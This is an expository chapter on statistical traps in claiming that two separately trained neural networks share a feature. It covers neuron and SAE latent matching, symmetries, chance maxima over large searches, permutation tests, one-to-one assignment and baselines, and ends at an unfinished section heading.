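# Statistical traps in claiming that two neural networks share a feature

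## What it means for two networks to share a feature

Researchers often report that two separately trained neural networks have learned "the same feature". The evidence may be a high correlation between two neurons, a high similarity score between two layers, or a transplant of internal activity from one network to the other that leaves performance intact. These findings support different claims, and some can arise by chance or from how the researcher ran the comparison.

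### Units, features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network passes an input, such as an image or a piece of text, through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations. A unit is one measured component of a network, in the simplest case a neuron. A neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by learned weights, adds the results and a learned constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. This function is often ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. Training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed, so two networks of the same design trained on the same data from different seeds end up with different weights.

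A layer's representation matrix is a table of its activations, with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of the layer's d neurons. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of comparison methods, describes a row as the network's representation of one input and a column as one neuron's response to all of them. For a language model, a row usually stands for one token (a word or piece of a word) in its context. Most comparisons start from two such matrices made from the same inputs in the same order, so each row in one corresponds to the same row in the other, but the columns have no such built-in correspondence.

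In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same architecture from different random initializations. The four reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%, and the researchers asked whether they had learned the same features or radically different ones that worked equally well. They called the first possibility "convergent learning". The term covered individual units that are alike across networks, and also groups of units that span the same low-dimensional space even where no single unit has a counterpart.

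Five years later, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into what researchers now call the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Their essay, *Zoom In*, focused on the image classifier InceptionV1. They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between coarse and fine patterns, recur in several image networks of different design. They wrote that researchers could compile a periodic table of visual features if the strongest form of the hypothesis held, but would have to study a few important models individually if it were mostly false.

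A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve at a particular angle. Olah and colleagues identified each feature with a direction in a layer's activation space. For each input, the layer's d activations are the coordinates of a point in this d-dimensional space, and a direction is a weighted combination of units. Projecting the point onto the direction gives one number, the strength of the feature for that input. A single neuron is the special case in which only one unit has nonzero weight.

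Comparing networks neuron by neuron can mislead because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron may have a partner in another network that shares only one of its meanings. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. A d-dimensional space has only d mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, and their overlap causes little interference as long as few features are active at once.

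To pull such features apart, Bricken and colleagues, and also Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small model trained to rewrite a layer's activation vector x as a sum of a few learned directions, each called a latent. Its encoder computes a coefficient for every latent i, and its decoder adds the directions back together:

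fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + βᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector wᵢ determines which activations the latent responds to. The latent contributes its decoder direction dᵢ, which has length one, to the reconstruction x̂, while b and βᵢ are learned constants. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σᵢ fᵢ(x). The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises total activity, which pushes most coefficients to zero on any one input. The balance between them is set by α. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons this way, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

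An SAE latent has a value on every input, so it can fill a column of a representation matrix just as a neuron can. But *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) notes that two SAEs trained on the same activations from different seeds learn different latents. So when the latents of two networks disagree, the difference may be in the networks themselves or only in the SAEs.

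### Correlation, cosine and the freedom to rearrange

The standard score for two units is the Pearson correlation. If u and v are their activations on the same n inputs, with means ū and v̄, then

r = Σₖ (uₖ − ū)(vₖ − v̄) / √( Σₖ (uₖ − ū)² · Σₖ (vₖ − v̄)² )

The Pearson correlation between two units' activations equals 1 when one activation is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and 0 when the two have no linear relation. Li and colleagues chose it because it does not depend on the scale of the activations.

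Cosine similarity, u · v / (‖u‖‖v‖), is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Its formula is the same as correlation's, but without subtracting the means. For example, two units with activations (10, 10, 11, 11) and (10, 11, 10, 11) on four inputs have a correlation of exactly 0, since knowing whether one is at its higher value doesn't help predict the other. Their cosine similarity is still 0.998, because both units' activations are large relative to how much they vary.

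Researchers also use cosine similarity to compare directions, such as the decoder directions of two latents. This comparison requires both directions to be in the same coordinate system, as they are for two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model. Two separately trained networks have no common coordinate system, because a network can compute the same function with many different internal arrangements.

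The simplest rearrangement is to reorder a layer's neurons. A hidden layer passes on a sum over its neurons, Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ), where wⱼ and bⱼ are a neuron's incoming weights and bias, σ is the nonlinear function and aⱼ holds its outgoing weights. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that shuffling the neurons together with their weights only reorders the terms, so the sum stays the same for every input. Neuron 17 in one network may therefore match neuron 302 in another network that computes the same function. With ReLU, one can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the function. Correlation can still identify matching neurons after both changes, provided the researcher compares each neuron with every neuron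 in the other network's layer.

Rotation is more awkward to handle in transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer carries a running vector called the residual stream, which each block reads from and adds to. *QuaRot* (2024), a paper on running language models at low numerical precision, restates a theorem by Ashkboos and colleagues that rotating this vector, with matching changes to the weights, leaves the model's output unchanged. If a block reads the stream x through a weight matrix W, we can replace x with Qx, where Q is a rotation, and W with WQᵀ. Since QᵀQ is the identity, WQᵀQx = Wx, so the nonlinear function inside the block receives the same numbers as before. Multiplying the block's output matrix by Q rotates its contribution to match. Between blocks, a step called RMSNorm divides the vector by its length, which rotation does not change.

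Some transformers instead use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this subtraction singles out one direction and breaks the symmetry, but that moving it into the neighbouring weights restores the symmetry. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), the rearrangement can also produce a wider network that computes the same function, by using a rectangular matrix with perpendicular columns of length one.

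Two language models could agree on every output even if each residual-stream coordinate of one is a mixture of all the coordinates of the other. A search for matching coordinates might then find nothing and wrongly suggest that the models have little in common. Comparing individual neurons inside a block is more reliable, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and an arbitrary rotation there would change the result.

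Anyone comparing networks has to decide in advance which differences to ignore. Klabunde and colleagues formalize this by calling two representations equivalent if a transformation from a chosen group, such as reorderings or rotations, turns one into the other. A measure that ignores those transformations cannot tell equivalent representations apart.

### Five claims behind one phrase

"The same feature" can mean that two units fire on the same inputs. This is a correlational match, and it covers only the inputs tested. Olah and colleagues noted that a detector for fur texture and a sophisticated detector for dog bodies could be highly correlated and still be importantly different features.

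Sharing a feature can also mean that two layers have the same geometry up to rotation, so that the distances and angles among the inputs are the same in both. Two methods address this claim. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores how alike two layers' patterns of similarity among inputs are, and Procrustes alignment finds the best rotation of one layer onto the other. A rotated copy of a layer satisfies the claim perfectly, even if no individual unit in one layer matches a unit in the other. Agreement on each input's nearest neighbours is a weaker criterion than agreement on all distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that four studies of the same pretrained models disagreed about whether large models converge on a common representation partly because the studies applied criteria of different strength.

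Under a more permissive definition, two networks share a feature if the same information can be read from both. This is usually tested with a linear probe, which *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes as an ordinary linear classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a layer's activations. If probes trained on a layer of each network can separate harmful requests from harmless ones, both layers contain information that distinguishes the two. That information may still account for most of the variation in one layer's activations and very little in the other's, and the later layers of either network may not use it.

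Researchers disagree about how much freedom such a reading should allow. Klabunde and colleagues recount an argument by Raghu and colleagues that two layers related by an invertible linear map should count as the same, because the next layer could undo the map. Kornblith and colleagues replied that this standard is absurd when a layer has more units than there are inputs, because it makes all representations of full rank equivalent. The objection seems right for small sets of inputs, where a flexible enough map can fit almost anything.

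A further claim is that the layers can be exchanged without loss of performance. Stitching tests this by joining the early layers of network A to the late layers of network B through a small trained map and measuring how well the hybrid performs. Success means that A's layer supplies the information B's later layers need, though A may use that information differently.

The last claim is that manipulating the feature has the same effect in both networks. To test this, a researcher removes the feature's contribution (an ablation) or replaces it with a value from another input or another network (an interchange intervention), then compares how the outputs change. If they change in the same way, the match is causal. Bricken and colleagues distinguish this from a correlational match, which treats a feature as a function that assigns values to data instead of defining it by its downstream effects.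 Two units can match in the correlational sense but not the causal one, because the weights before a unit determine when it fires and the weights after it determine what the firing does. For example, two units might both respond to mentions of weapons, but one makes a refusal more likely while the other only raises the probability of the word "rifle". Li points out that even two latents with the same decoder direction can have different effects when removed if they are active on different parts of an image.

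Some of these claims imply others. If one layer is an exact rotated copy of another on every possible input, then any linear probe on the first has an equivalent on the second, and the rotation itself works as the stitching map. The reverse is not true, because a probe or a stitching map can succeed on layers whose geometry differs. Identical layers can also feed different later layers, so shared geometry does not guarantee a shared effect.

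Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, instead distinguish four kinds of universality. Functional universality means that two networks, or parts of them, produce the same outputs for the same inputs. Algorithmic universality means that they compute those outputs by the same steps. Two transformers that both learn to sort strings might, for example, use different procedures. Representational universality concerns what information the layers hold, and implementation universality means that individual components, such as a neuron for French text, do the same specialised job. Shared geometry and shared information both belong under representational universality. Implementation universality covers both firing alike and acting alike, which is a reason to keep those two claims separate. None of the five claims establishes a shared algorithm.

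### Why safety work depends on the answer

Much of the practical value of interpretability depends on findings that apply beyond the model in which they were made. Bricken and colleagues say that universality affects whether hard-earned lessons from one model will generalise to others. Gurnee and colleagues say it also affects where researchers should direct their effort. If circuits differ completely from model to model, working one out by hand makes less sense than building automated methods that can be rerun on each model.

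*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the misuse monitors in the public versions of Google's Gemini. Probes need little extra computation because they read activations the model has already computed. Developers replace their models often, though, and training a new probe means collecting labelled prompts, extracting activations and fitting again. Reusing the old probe avoids this work but relies on what Tsatsos calls the preserved-representation assumption, that the successor represents harmfulness similarly enough to its base model for the old probe to keep working.

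Reusing a probe on a successor model without changing the probe's weights requires more than the presence of the same information. This is still the easier case, because the successor starts from its base model's weights and inherits its coordinates. When the networks are trained from scratch, a researcher must first find a matching feature in the other network or a map between their layers. A false match could leave an auditor with a monitor that runs normally but tracks the wrong thing.

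### The usual pipeline

Most claims about shared units come out of the same sequence of choices. The study by Gurnee and colleagues shows all of them.

1. Choose the units. They took the neurons inside the feed-forward blocks of five GPT-2 language models of one design, trained from different seeds. The medium-sized version has 98,304 such neurons.
2. Choose the inputs. They used 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. This choice can settle the outcome by itself: pictures of cats and bears would separate a fur detector from a dog detector, and a collection in which every furry thing is a dog might not.
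3. Score the pairs. The score was the Pearson correlation.
4. Search for a partner. For each neuron in the first model they kept the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four. The neuron that attains it is the match. For the medium-sized models this means about 9.7 billion pairs for every two networks.
5. Compare with a baseline, the score to expect if the claimed relation were absent. They repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations in the other model by a random matrix, roughly a rotation, which mixes the individual neurons together. The real maximum minus this one, averaged over the four models, is a neuron's excess correlation.
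6. Apply a threshold. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, while granting that there is "no principled threshold".
7. Report a share, here the number of universal neurons divided by all the neurons in the model.

Some other studies use SAE latents instead of neurons, or require a one-to-one pairing, whereas Gurnee and colleagues let several neurons have the same partner. Each of these choices can change the final percentage, even for the same networks.

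Comparisons of whole layers work in much the same way, except that they give one score for each pair of layers and often do not report what share of features match. They also involve a search. Three of the four studies that Shi and colleagues examine report the highest score among all pairs of layers in the two models, so that score is again the best of many.

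## Searching millions of pairs for the best match

One person who tosses a fair coin ten times is unlikely to get ten heads, but if 10,000 people do so, about ten of them will. Similarly, when a researcher searches many candidate units for a match to a given unit, the best candidate can score high by chance even if none of them is related to it. The best score depends on the number of candidates and, much more strongly, on the number of independent inputs.

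### The largest correlation to expect by chance

Suppose that a unit in network A and a unit in network B are unrelated, and that we record both on n independent inputs. Their correlation r will rarely be exactly 0. It scatters around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, and unless the activations include extreme values it roughly follows a bell curve. The probability that r reaches some value t is then at most about

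P(r ≥ t) ≤ exp(−n t² / 2)

If network B offers M candidates, the probability that at least one of them reaches t cannot exceed the sum of the M separate probabilities:

P(largest r ≥ t) ≤ M · exp(−n t² / 2)

The right-hand side equals 1 when n t² / 2 = ln M, which gives

t = √(2 ln M / n)

The best chance correlation will seldom be much higher than this. With 100,000 candidates, the probability that it exceeds t by 20% or more is below 1%. This bound comes from adding up the probabilities for each candidate, which does not require the candidates to be independent. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) make this point in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, where they use the same argument for searches over layers.

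In the medium-sized GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues compared, each neuron has 98,304 possible partners in another model. The natural logarithm of 98,304 is about 11.5, so t is about 4.8/√n. The best partner of an unrelated neuron could reach a correlation of about 0.15 with 1,000 independent inputs, but only about 0.0005 with 100 million. For 1,000 inputs, a sharper approximation for independent candidates, which Gröger and colleagues also give, puts the typical value at 0.14.

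A search for the best match anywhere in the two models covers 98,304², or about 9.66 billion, pairs. Squaring the number of candidates doubles the logarithm, so t grows only by a factor of √2, to about 0.21 for 1,000 inputs and 0.0007 for 100 million. Halving the number of inputs would raise t by the same factor.

Gurnee and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.5 for excess correlation, about a thousand times the chance level for 100 million independent inputs. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), used the same kind of search and the same cut-off with 5 million tokens, where the chance level for 98,304 candidates would still be only about 0.002. In studies of this size, the number of candidates alone cannot explain the matches. Searching many candidates remains a problem when the set of inputs is small, the inputs depend on one another, or the units are rarely active.

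Small samples are also common in other fields that search large tables. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, give an example from genetics with 47,292 candidate measurements of gene activity and only 90 people. By the formula above, the best single candidate could reach a correlation of nearly 0.5 by chance. A standard selection method picked 25 candidates, and a weighted sum of these had a correlation of 0.92 with the gene being predicted. They argue for comparing this figure with the best chance fit from any 25 candidates, which can be far higher than the best from one. The same caution applies when matching a unit in one network to a combination of units in another.

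Using more inputs does not lower the best score expected by chance when the score compares decoder directions. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, so d replaces n in the formula. For two SAEs with 24,576 latents each, trained on the same 768-dimensional layer, the best of 24,576 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.16 with a given latent's direction.

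### Tokens that depend on their neighbours

Neighbouring tokens share a topic, a language and a style, so the activations of many units change slowly along a text. Two such units can rise and fall together for long stretches by chance, which makes high chance correlations more common. Suppose that each unit's correlation with its own value k tokens later is φᵏ. By a standard result in time-series statistics, n tokens then give about as much evidence as n(1 − φ²)/(1 + φ²) independent ones. For φ = 0.9, 10,000 tokens are equivalent to about 1,050 independent ones, and the chance level for 98,304 candidates rises from 0.05 to 0.15.

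*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) treats whole documents as the independent samples. One experiment used 768 story openings of 128 tokens on each of two topics, animals and family. That makes 98,304 tokens per topic, which happens to be the number of neurons in GPT-2 medium. A search among that many neurons would have a chance level of 0.015 if every token were independent, but 0.17 if only the documents were. Even if only documents count as independent, the 100 million tokens used by Gurnee and colleagues are probably enough. If they came from documents of 1,000 tokens each, there would be 100,000 documents and a chance level of about 0.015.

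Suvorikova and colleagues used a document bootstrap to measure the uncertainty in their results. They drew documents at random with replacement, recomputed every comparison on the new sample, and repeated this many times to see how much the results varied. In a simulation with a known answer, the 95% intervals contained the true value 94.5–95.5% of the time. The intervals contained the true value much less often in another simulation, where a few rare documents had a large effect.

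More text also cannot make up for having few networks. Suvorikova and colleagues estimated how much more SAEs from different seeds disagreed on family stories than on animal stories. With five SAEs, the choice of seeds contributed a standard error of 0.0038 to this estimate, about twice the 0.0018 from the choice of documents.

### Rare features

The formula can fail badly for SAE latents that fire on only a handful of tokens in a large collection. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared the transformer Pythia-160M with a version of Mamba, a language model that carries information forward in a running state. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on each of Mamba's 24 layers, which gave 589,824 candidates. For each Pythia latent, they recorded the highest correlation with any candidate over 1 million tokens.

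The formula gives a chance level of only 0.005 for this search, and the average best correlation was 0.74. But suppose every latent fires on 3 of the million tokens, at random and always with the same strength. The probability that a given candidate shares a token with a given latent is about 3 × 3 / 1,000,000, or 9 in a million. Among 589,824 candidates, about 5 will share one. Since the mean activations are close to 0, the correlation is roughly the number of shared tokens divided by 3, so each of these candidates has a correlation of about 0.33 by chance.

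The standard deviation of a chance correlation is still 0.001 here, just as the formula assumes. The shape of the distribution is different, however, with nearly all values close to 0 and a few jumps to 0.33. The problem shrinks quickly as latents fire more often:

| Tokens on which each latent fires, out of 1 million | Typical best chance correlation among 589,824 candidates |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 |
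| 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.02 |

Unequal activations make the problem worse for rarely active latents. Suppose each latent activates on three tokens, with an activation of 10 on one and 1 on the other two. Two latents that share only their strongest token have a correlation of 100/102, or 0.98. About 45% of latents would have at least one such partner by chance, so a nearly perfect score could come from a single shared token.

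These firing patterns are invented, so they do not show how many of the matches Wang and colleagues found are accidental. The pairs they found with correlations near 1 were mostly simple features that respond to particular tokens, such as punctuation marks or digits. Many of these features fire often enough to rule out coincidence. Wang and colleagues also ran the same search on the two models' neurons and found almost no similarity, which suggests that a large search does not by itself produce high scores for units that are often active. It may still do so for latents that rarely fire.

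A researcher can require each latent to have fired a minimum number of times, or collect more text until rare latents have fired often enough. The minimum is easier to apply, but it may remove the features for unusual inputs that a safety auditor most wants to find. Rare features may also really differ more between networks. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that language models and text-embedding models agree less about the neighbours of rare words than about those of common ones. An unfiltered search could hide such a difference, because chance inflates the scores of rare features most.

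### Counting errors across many tests

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a score at least as high as the observed one. If a researcher accepts every pair with a p-value below 0.05, about 5% of unrelated pairs will pass. For 9.66 billion unrelated pairs, that would be about 483 million false matches.

One remedy is to control the family-wise error rate, the probability of making even one false claim across all the tests. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. For 120 tests at the 5% level, each p-value has to be below about 0.0004. Suvorikova and colleagues used this correction in 120 tests of whether the correspondence between latents of two SAEs was the same for animal stories as for family stories, and found a difference in 91. For 9.66 billion pairs, each p-value would have to be below about 5 in a trillion.

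A less strict choice is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported claims that are false. The researcher first chooses a tolerable share, q. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k where the p-value is at most kq/m, and accepts the first k matches. This suits a study that reports what proportion of features two networks share, since a few false matches hardly change the answer. Someone who plans to build a monitor on a single match needs stronger assurance about that match.

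*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controlled the false discovery rate in a related search for latents that carry information about whether a film review is positive. The study used 4,096 sentences and the 512 most active latents of an SAE on Pythia-70M. For each latent, Enkhbayar generated an artificial "knockoff" with the same pattern of correlations but no information of its own about the label. A classifier then took both versions as inputs, and each latent's score was the weight of the real version minus the weight of the knockoff. Useless latents are equally likely to get positive and negative scores, so the number of strongly negative scores is an estimate of how many strongly positive scores belong to useless latents. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, this procedure selected 129 latents.

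Enkhbayar suggests reporting that at most 10% of the 129 are false positives, but that guarantee holds only on average over many repetitions of the study. It also depends on how well a bell curve describes the latents, and the fit is doubtful when activations are often exactly zero. The other 383 latents may still carry information about sentiment, since a weak signal can miss the cut-off.

### Shuffling first, then taking the maximum

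A permutation test estimates the chance level from the data, without assuming a bell curve. The researcher shuffles the rows of network B's representation matrix, which pairs A's response to each input with B's response to some other input. Every unit keeps exactly the same set of activations, including any extreme values, but the correspondence between the networks is gone. After K shuffles, the p-value is

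p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

The added 1 counts the real pairing as one of the possible arrangements. If the pairing makes no difference, the real score is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 scores, so p falls to 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles.

A test of the best match has to include the search:

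1. Run the whole search on the real data and record the best score.
2. Shuffle the inputs for network B, using the same shuffle for all its units.
3. Run the whole search again and record the best score, whichever pair it comes from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times, and put the best scores into the formula for p.

Finding the best pair first and then shuffling only that pair is a mistake. With 1,000 inputs and 98,304 candidates, an accidental best match of 0.14 would lie more than four standard deviations above the mean of that pair's shuffled scores and look highly significant, even though repeating the whole search on shuffled data would typically produce a best score about as high.

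Applying the same shuffle to all of B's units preserves the correlations among them, so a hundred near-copies of one neuron count as roughly one candidate instead of the hundred assumed by a Bonferroni correction. The test also applies to searches within one model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a search for the SAE latent whose average activation differs most between two groups of prompts. The largest real difference was 31.55. When the prompts were randomly relabelled, the largest difference averaged 1.43, and none of 200 relabellings came close to the real value. The p-value is therefore 1/201, or just under 0.005.

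This is also the smallest p-value that 200 shuffles can give, which is a problem when a researcher tests each of 98,304 neurons separately. A Bonferroni correction would require nearly 2 million shuffles. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a 5% target, no neuron could pass unless about 9,800 of them reached this minimum. The researcher can avoid this problem by recording only the best score from each shuffled search. Any real pair that scores higher than 95% of these best scores is significant at the 5% level, accounting for the whole search.

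A significant result shows only that two units respond to the same inputs more than expected by chance. An obvious property shared by those inputs could still explain the overlap.

### Searching over layers

Comparisons of whole layers involve fewer candidates but often use fewer inputs too. Two models with 24 layers each have 576 pairs of layers to compare. Reporting only the highest score creates a bias that Gröger and colleagues call the depth confounder. Deeper models have more pairs to choose from and can seem more alike for this reason alone.

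They demonstrated it with artificial models whose layers consisted of independent random numbers, so that nothing in one model corresponded to anything in the other. They scored every pair of layers with CKA and kept the maximum. This maximum was clearly higher for models with 128 layers than for models with 2, although the true similarity was zero in both cases. By the formula, going from 4 pairs to 16,384 raises the chance level of the maximum from 1.7 to 4.4 standard deviations above the average chance score. (That average is itself above zero for wide layers, which is a separate problem with CKA.)

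Gröger and colleagues then tried two corrections. They first corrected each pair of layers separately and took the maximum afterwards, but the score still rose with depth. They then shuffled the inputs, using the same shuffle for every layer, and took the maximum after each shuffle. With this correction, the score did not change with depth. Neighbouring layers in real networks resemble each other, so there are fewer distinct comparisons than pairs. The shuffled maximum accounts for this because the shuffled layers resemble each other just as much.

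### Data with an order in time

A permutation test is valid only if every shuffled pairing is as plausible as the real one when the networks are unrelated. Data ordered in time violate this condition. Free shuffling makes slowly varying signals jumpy, which reduces their chance correlations and makes the baseline too low.

Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *The Platonic Brain* with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through scalp sensors. Six people had watched the same episodes of a television series, and the researchers divided their recordings into windows of 5 to 10 seconds. They compared 14 models trained on EEG with one another and with vision and language models that processed the same scenes.

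The researchers slid one model's sequence along the other's and moved whatever ran off the end back to the beginning, instead of shuffling the windows freely. This circular shift breaks the correspondence between the two sequences but keeps each one as smooth as before. With n windows there are only n − 1 possible shifts, so they could try them all. They applied the same shift to every layer and took the maximum over pairs of layers each time. The smallest possible p-value is 1/n, or about 0.0009 for 1,080 windows.

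All 78 comparisons between EEG models from different families exceeded the shifted baseline on a measure of shared nearest neighbours, and 75 did so on CKA. The comparison with vision models gave weaker support to the idea that larger models become more alike. For one family of EEG models, nearest-neighbour agreement with the vision model DINOv2 rose with the size of the EEG model, but the shifted baseline rose at a similar rate. Agreement was above chance in all but one case, but the part above chance did not grow consistently with model size. Most of the apparent gain came from smoother representations in the larger models.

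A circular shift is valid only if the sequence behaves in much the same way throughout, so a steady drift over the recording would make the test unreliable. The shortest shifts also pair moments that are close together and therefore similar, which makes the test slightly too strict. For text, a researcher could shift a long stream of tokens or exchange whole documents of equal length. Gröger and colleagues likewise recommend shuffles that keep groups of related samples together.

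### Best partners and one-to-one assignment

A search that gives each unit its best partner can assign the same partner to several units. A one-to-one assignment uses each unit in the second network at most once, and the best assignment is the one with the highest total score. The Hungarian algorithm finds it without trying every possibility. Li used this algorithm to pair the latents of SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds, scoring each pair by the cosine between their decoder directions.

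The two rules can give different answers even for two units. Suppose A1 has a correlation of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. B1 is the best match for both A1 and A2. A one-to-one assignment pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because those correlations add up to 1.65, while the alternative adds up to only 1.0. The assignment therefore leaves out the most correlated pair, A1 and B1.

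Li and colleagues applied both rules to two of their image classifiers, comparing each layer with the same layer in the other network. The rules agreed for most units, especially where the correlation was high. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. The researchers suggest that the networks may use different numbers of units for the same group of features. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one of the six must be paired with an almost unrelated unit. A low score in a one-to-one assignment may therefore mean only that the other network divides the same information differently.

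In the first layer, the best-partner correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. The share of units without a match above 0.5 was 17% in the first convolutional layer, then 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three, and 75% in the fifth. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share a core of features but that each also learns some of its own. The size of the search hardly affects this conclusion. The first layer has only 96 units, so the best match expected by chance would be about 0.1 even with only 1,000 independent inputs. The weakest pairs, at 0.3, are probably related in some way, but their correlation is too low to call them the same feature.

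Suvorikova and colleagues avoid choosing between the two rules by letting each latent divide its activity among several counterparts. In one pair of SAEs, two latents both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". Nearly 99% of the first latent's activity went to the second, but that made up only 55% of the second latent's activity. A best-partner search starting from the first latent would report a match but miss that the second latent also covers something else.

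Matching units one-to-one does not remove the effect of a large search. Even if each unit chose in turn from the partners still available, most would have nearly as many candidates as before. A permutation test should therefore repeat the whole assignment after each shuffle.

### Checking matches on new inputs

The most direct protection is to find the partner on one set of inputs and measure the correlation on another. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 independent inputs and uses 500 for the search. The best of 98,304 unrelated neurons could reach a correlation of about 0.21 on these by chance. The other 500 inputs were not used to choose the pair, so if the match was accidental, its correlation on them will usually lie within 0.09 of zero. A real match will lose little of its correlation.

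The search does not inflate the average correlation of all such pairs on the new inputs, so that average is a fair basis for judging how similar two networks are. The highest correlation is not a fair basis, because the best of 98,304 unrelated pairs could again reach about 0.21 by chance. Claims about individual pairs still need a correction for the number of pairs checked.

The two sets must also be independent. If neighbouring tokens are split between them, an accidental match in one set can carry over to the other. Suvorikova and colleagues split their data by document. They used half of the documents to select the latents that contributed most to the difference between topics, then measured those contributions on the other half. New inputs test rare latents severely, because two latents that fired on the same token by accident are very unlikely to share another. But a latent that fired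 on 3 tokens in the first half may not fire at all in the second, which leaves its correlation undefined.

If the first half of a dataset cannot separate a fur detector from a dog detector, new inputs from the same dataset will not either, because they have the same peculiarities.

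## Choosing the baseline a match must beat

Testing on new inputs exposes a match that arose by chance, but not one that arose because both networks were given the same text. If a unit in each network responds to the word "the", the two units' activations will rise and fall together on any English text, because the text drives both. This will happen even if the networks have nothing else in common.

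Researchers calculate the baseline from an assumption called the null, and the choice of null determines what a high score rules out. The table lists four baselines, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Baseline | Null that a match rejects by beating it | What may still explain the match |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs for one network | The two units are unrelated | Anything the networks have in common, including the text |
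| A rotated layer in the other network | Any direction in the layer would match as well | Individual neurons that detect the same word |
| Untrained networks | The architecture and the input are enough | Training taught both units to detect the same word |
| Predictions from the current token | Both units merely detect a word | Phrases and other simple properties of the text |

The order is only rough, because the baselines control for different things. Two units that both respond to a document's topic share more than their responses to single words, but they may match no better than random directions in the layer.

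### Shuffled inputs

A permutation test that shuffles one network's inputs tests the null hypothesis that two units are unrelated. For two language models, this hypothesis is nearly always false because both models receive the same tokens in the same positions. Many units in both models depend on whether a token is a comma, how far into the text it is, or what language the surrounding text is in.

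A large sample can make even a tiny correlation statistically significant. With 100 million independent inputs, a correlation of 0.001 is ten standard deviations from zero, even though one unit accounts for only a millionth of the other's variance. Beating the shuffled baseline therefore rules out chance but gives no reason to call two units the same feature.

### A rotated layer

A rotated baseline tests whether individual neurons, rather than arbitrary directions in a layer, recur across networks. Gurnee and colleagues used it on five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. Shared neurons should be easier to find in such similar models, so the researchers expected the result to give a rough bound on how many neurons less similar networks share.

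Let rᵢⱼ be the correlation over 100 million tokens between neuron i in the first model and neuron j in another model m. Let r̄ᵢⱼ be its correlation with a random mix, a randomly weighted sum of the neurons in one layer of m. The neuron's excess correlation over the four other models is then

ϱᵢ = ¼ Σₘ ( maxⱼ rᵢⱼ − maxⱼ r̄ᵢⱼ )

For example, if a neuron's best correlations are 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, and its best mixes all reach 0.2, its excess correlation is 0.6.

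In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons had an excess correlation above the cut-off of 0.5. That is 1.27%, although Gurnee and colleagues report 1.23%. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family. The researchers suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but leave the question open. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small.

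The choice of partner model made little difference. A neuron's best correlation in the most favourable of the four other models exceeded its best correlation in the least favourable by an average of 0.049 for all neurons and 0.105 for the universal ones. Matched neurons also tended to lie at similar depths. The paper concluded that a few neurons recur, but that individual neurons are the wrong unit for understanding most of what a network does.

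### What the rotation controls

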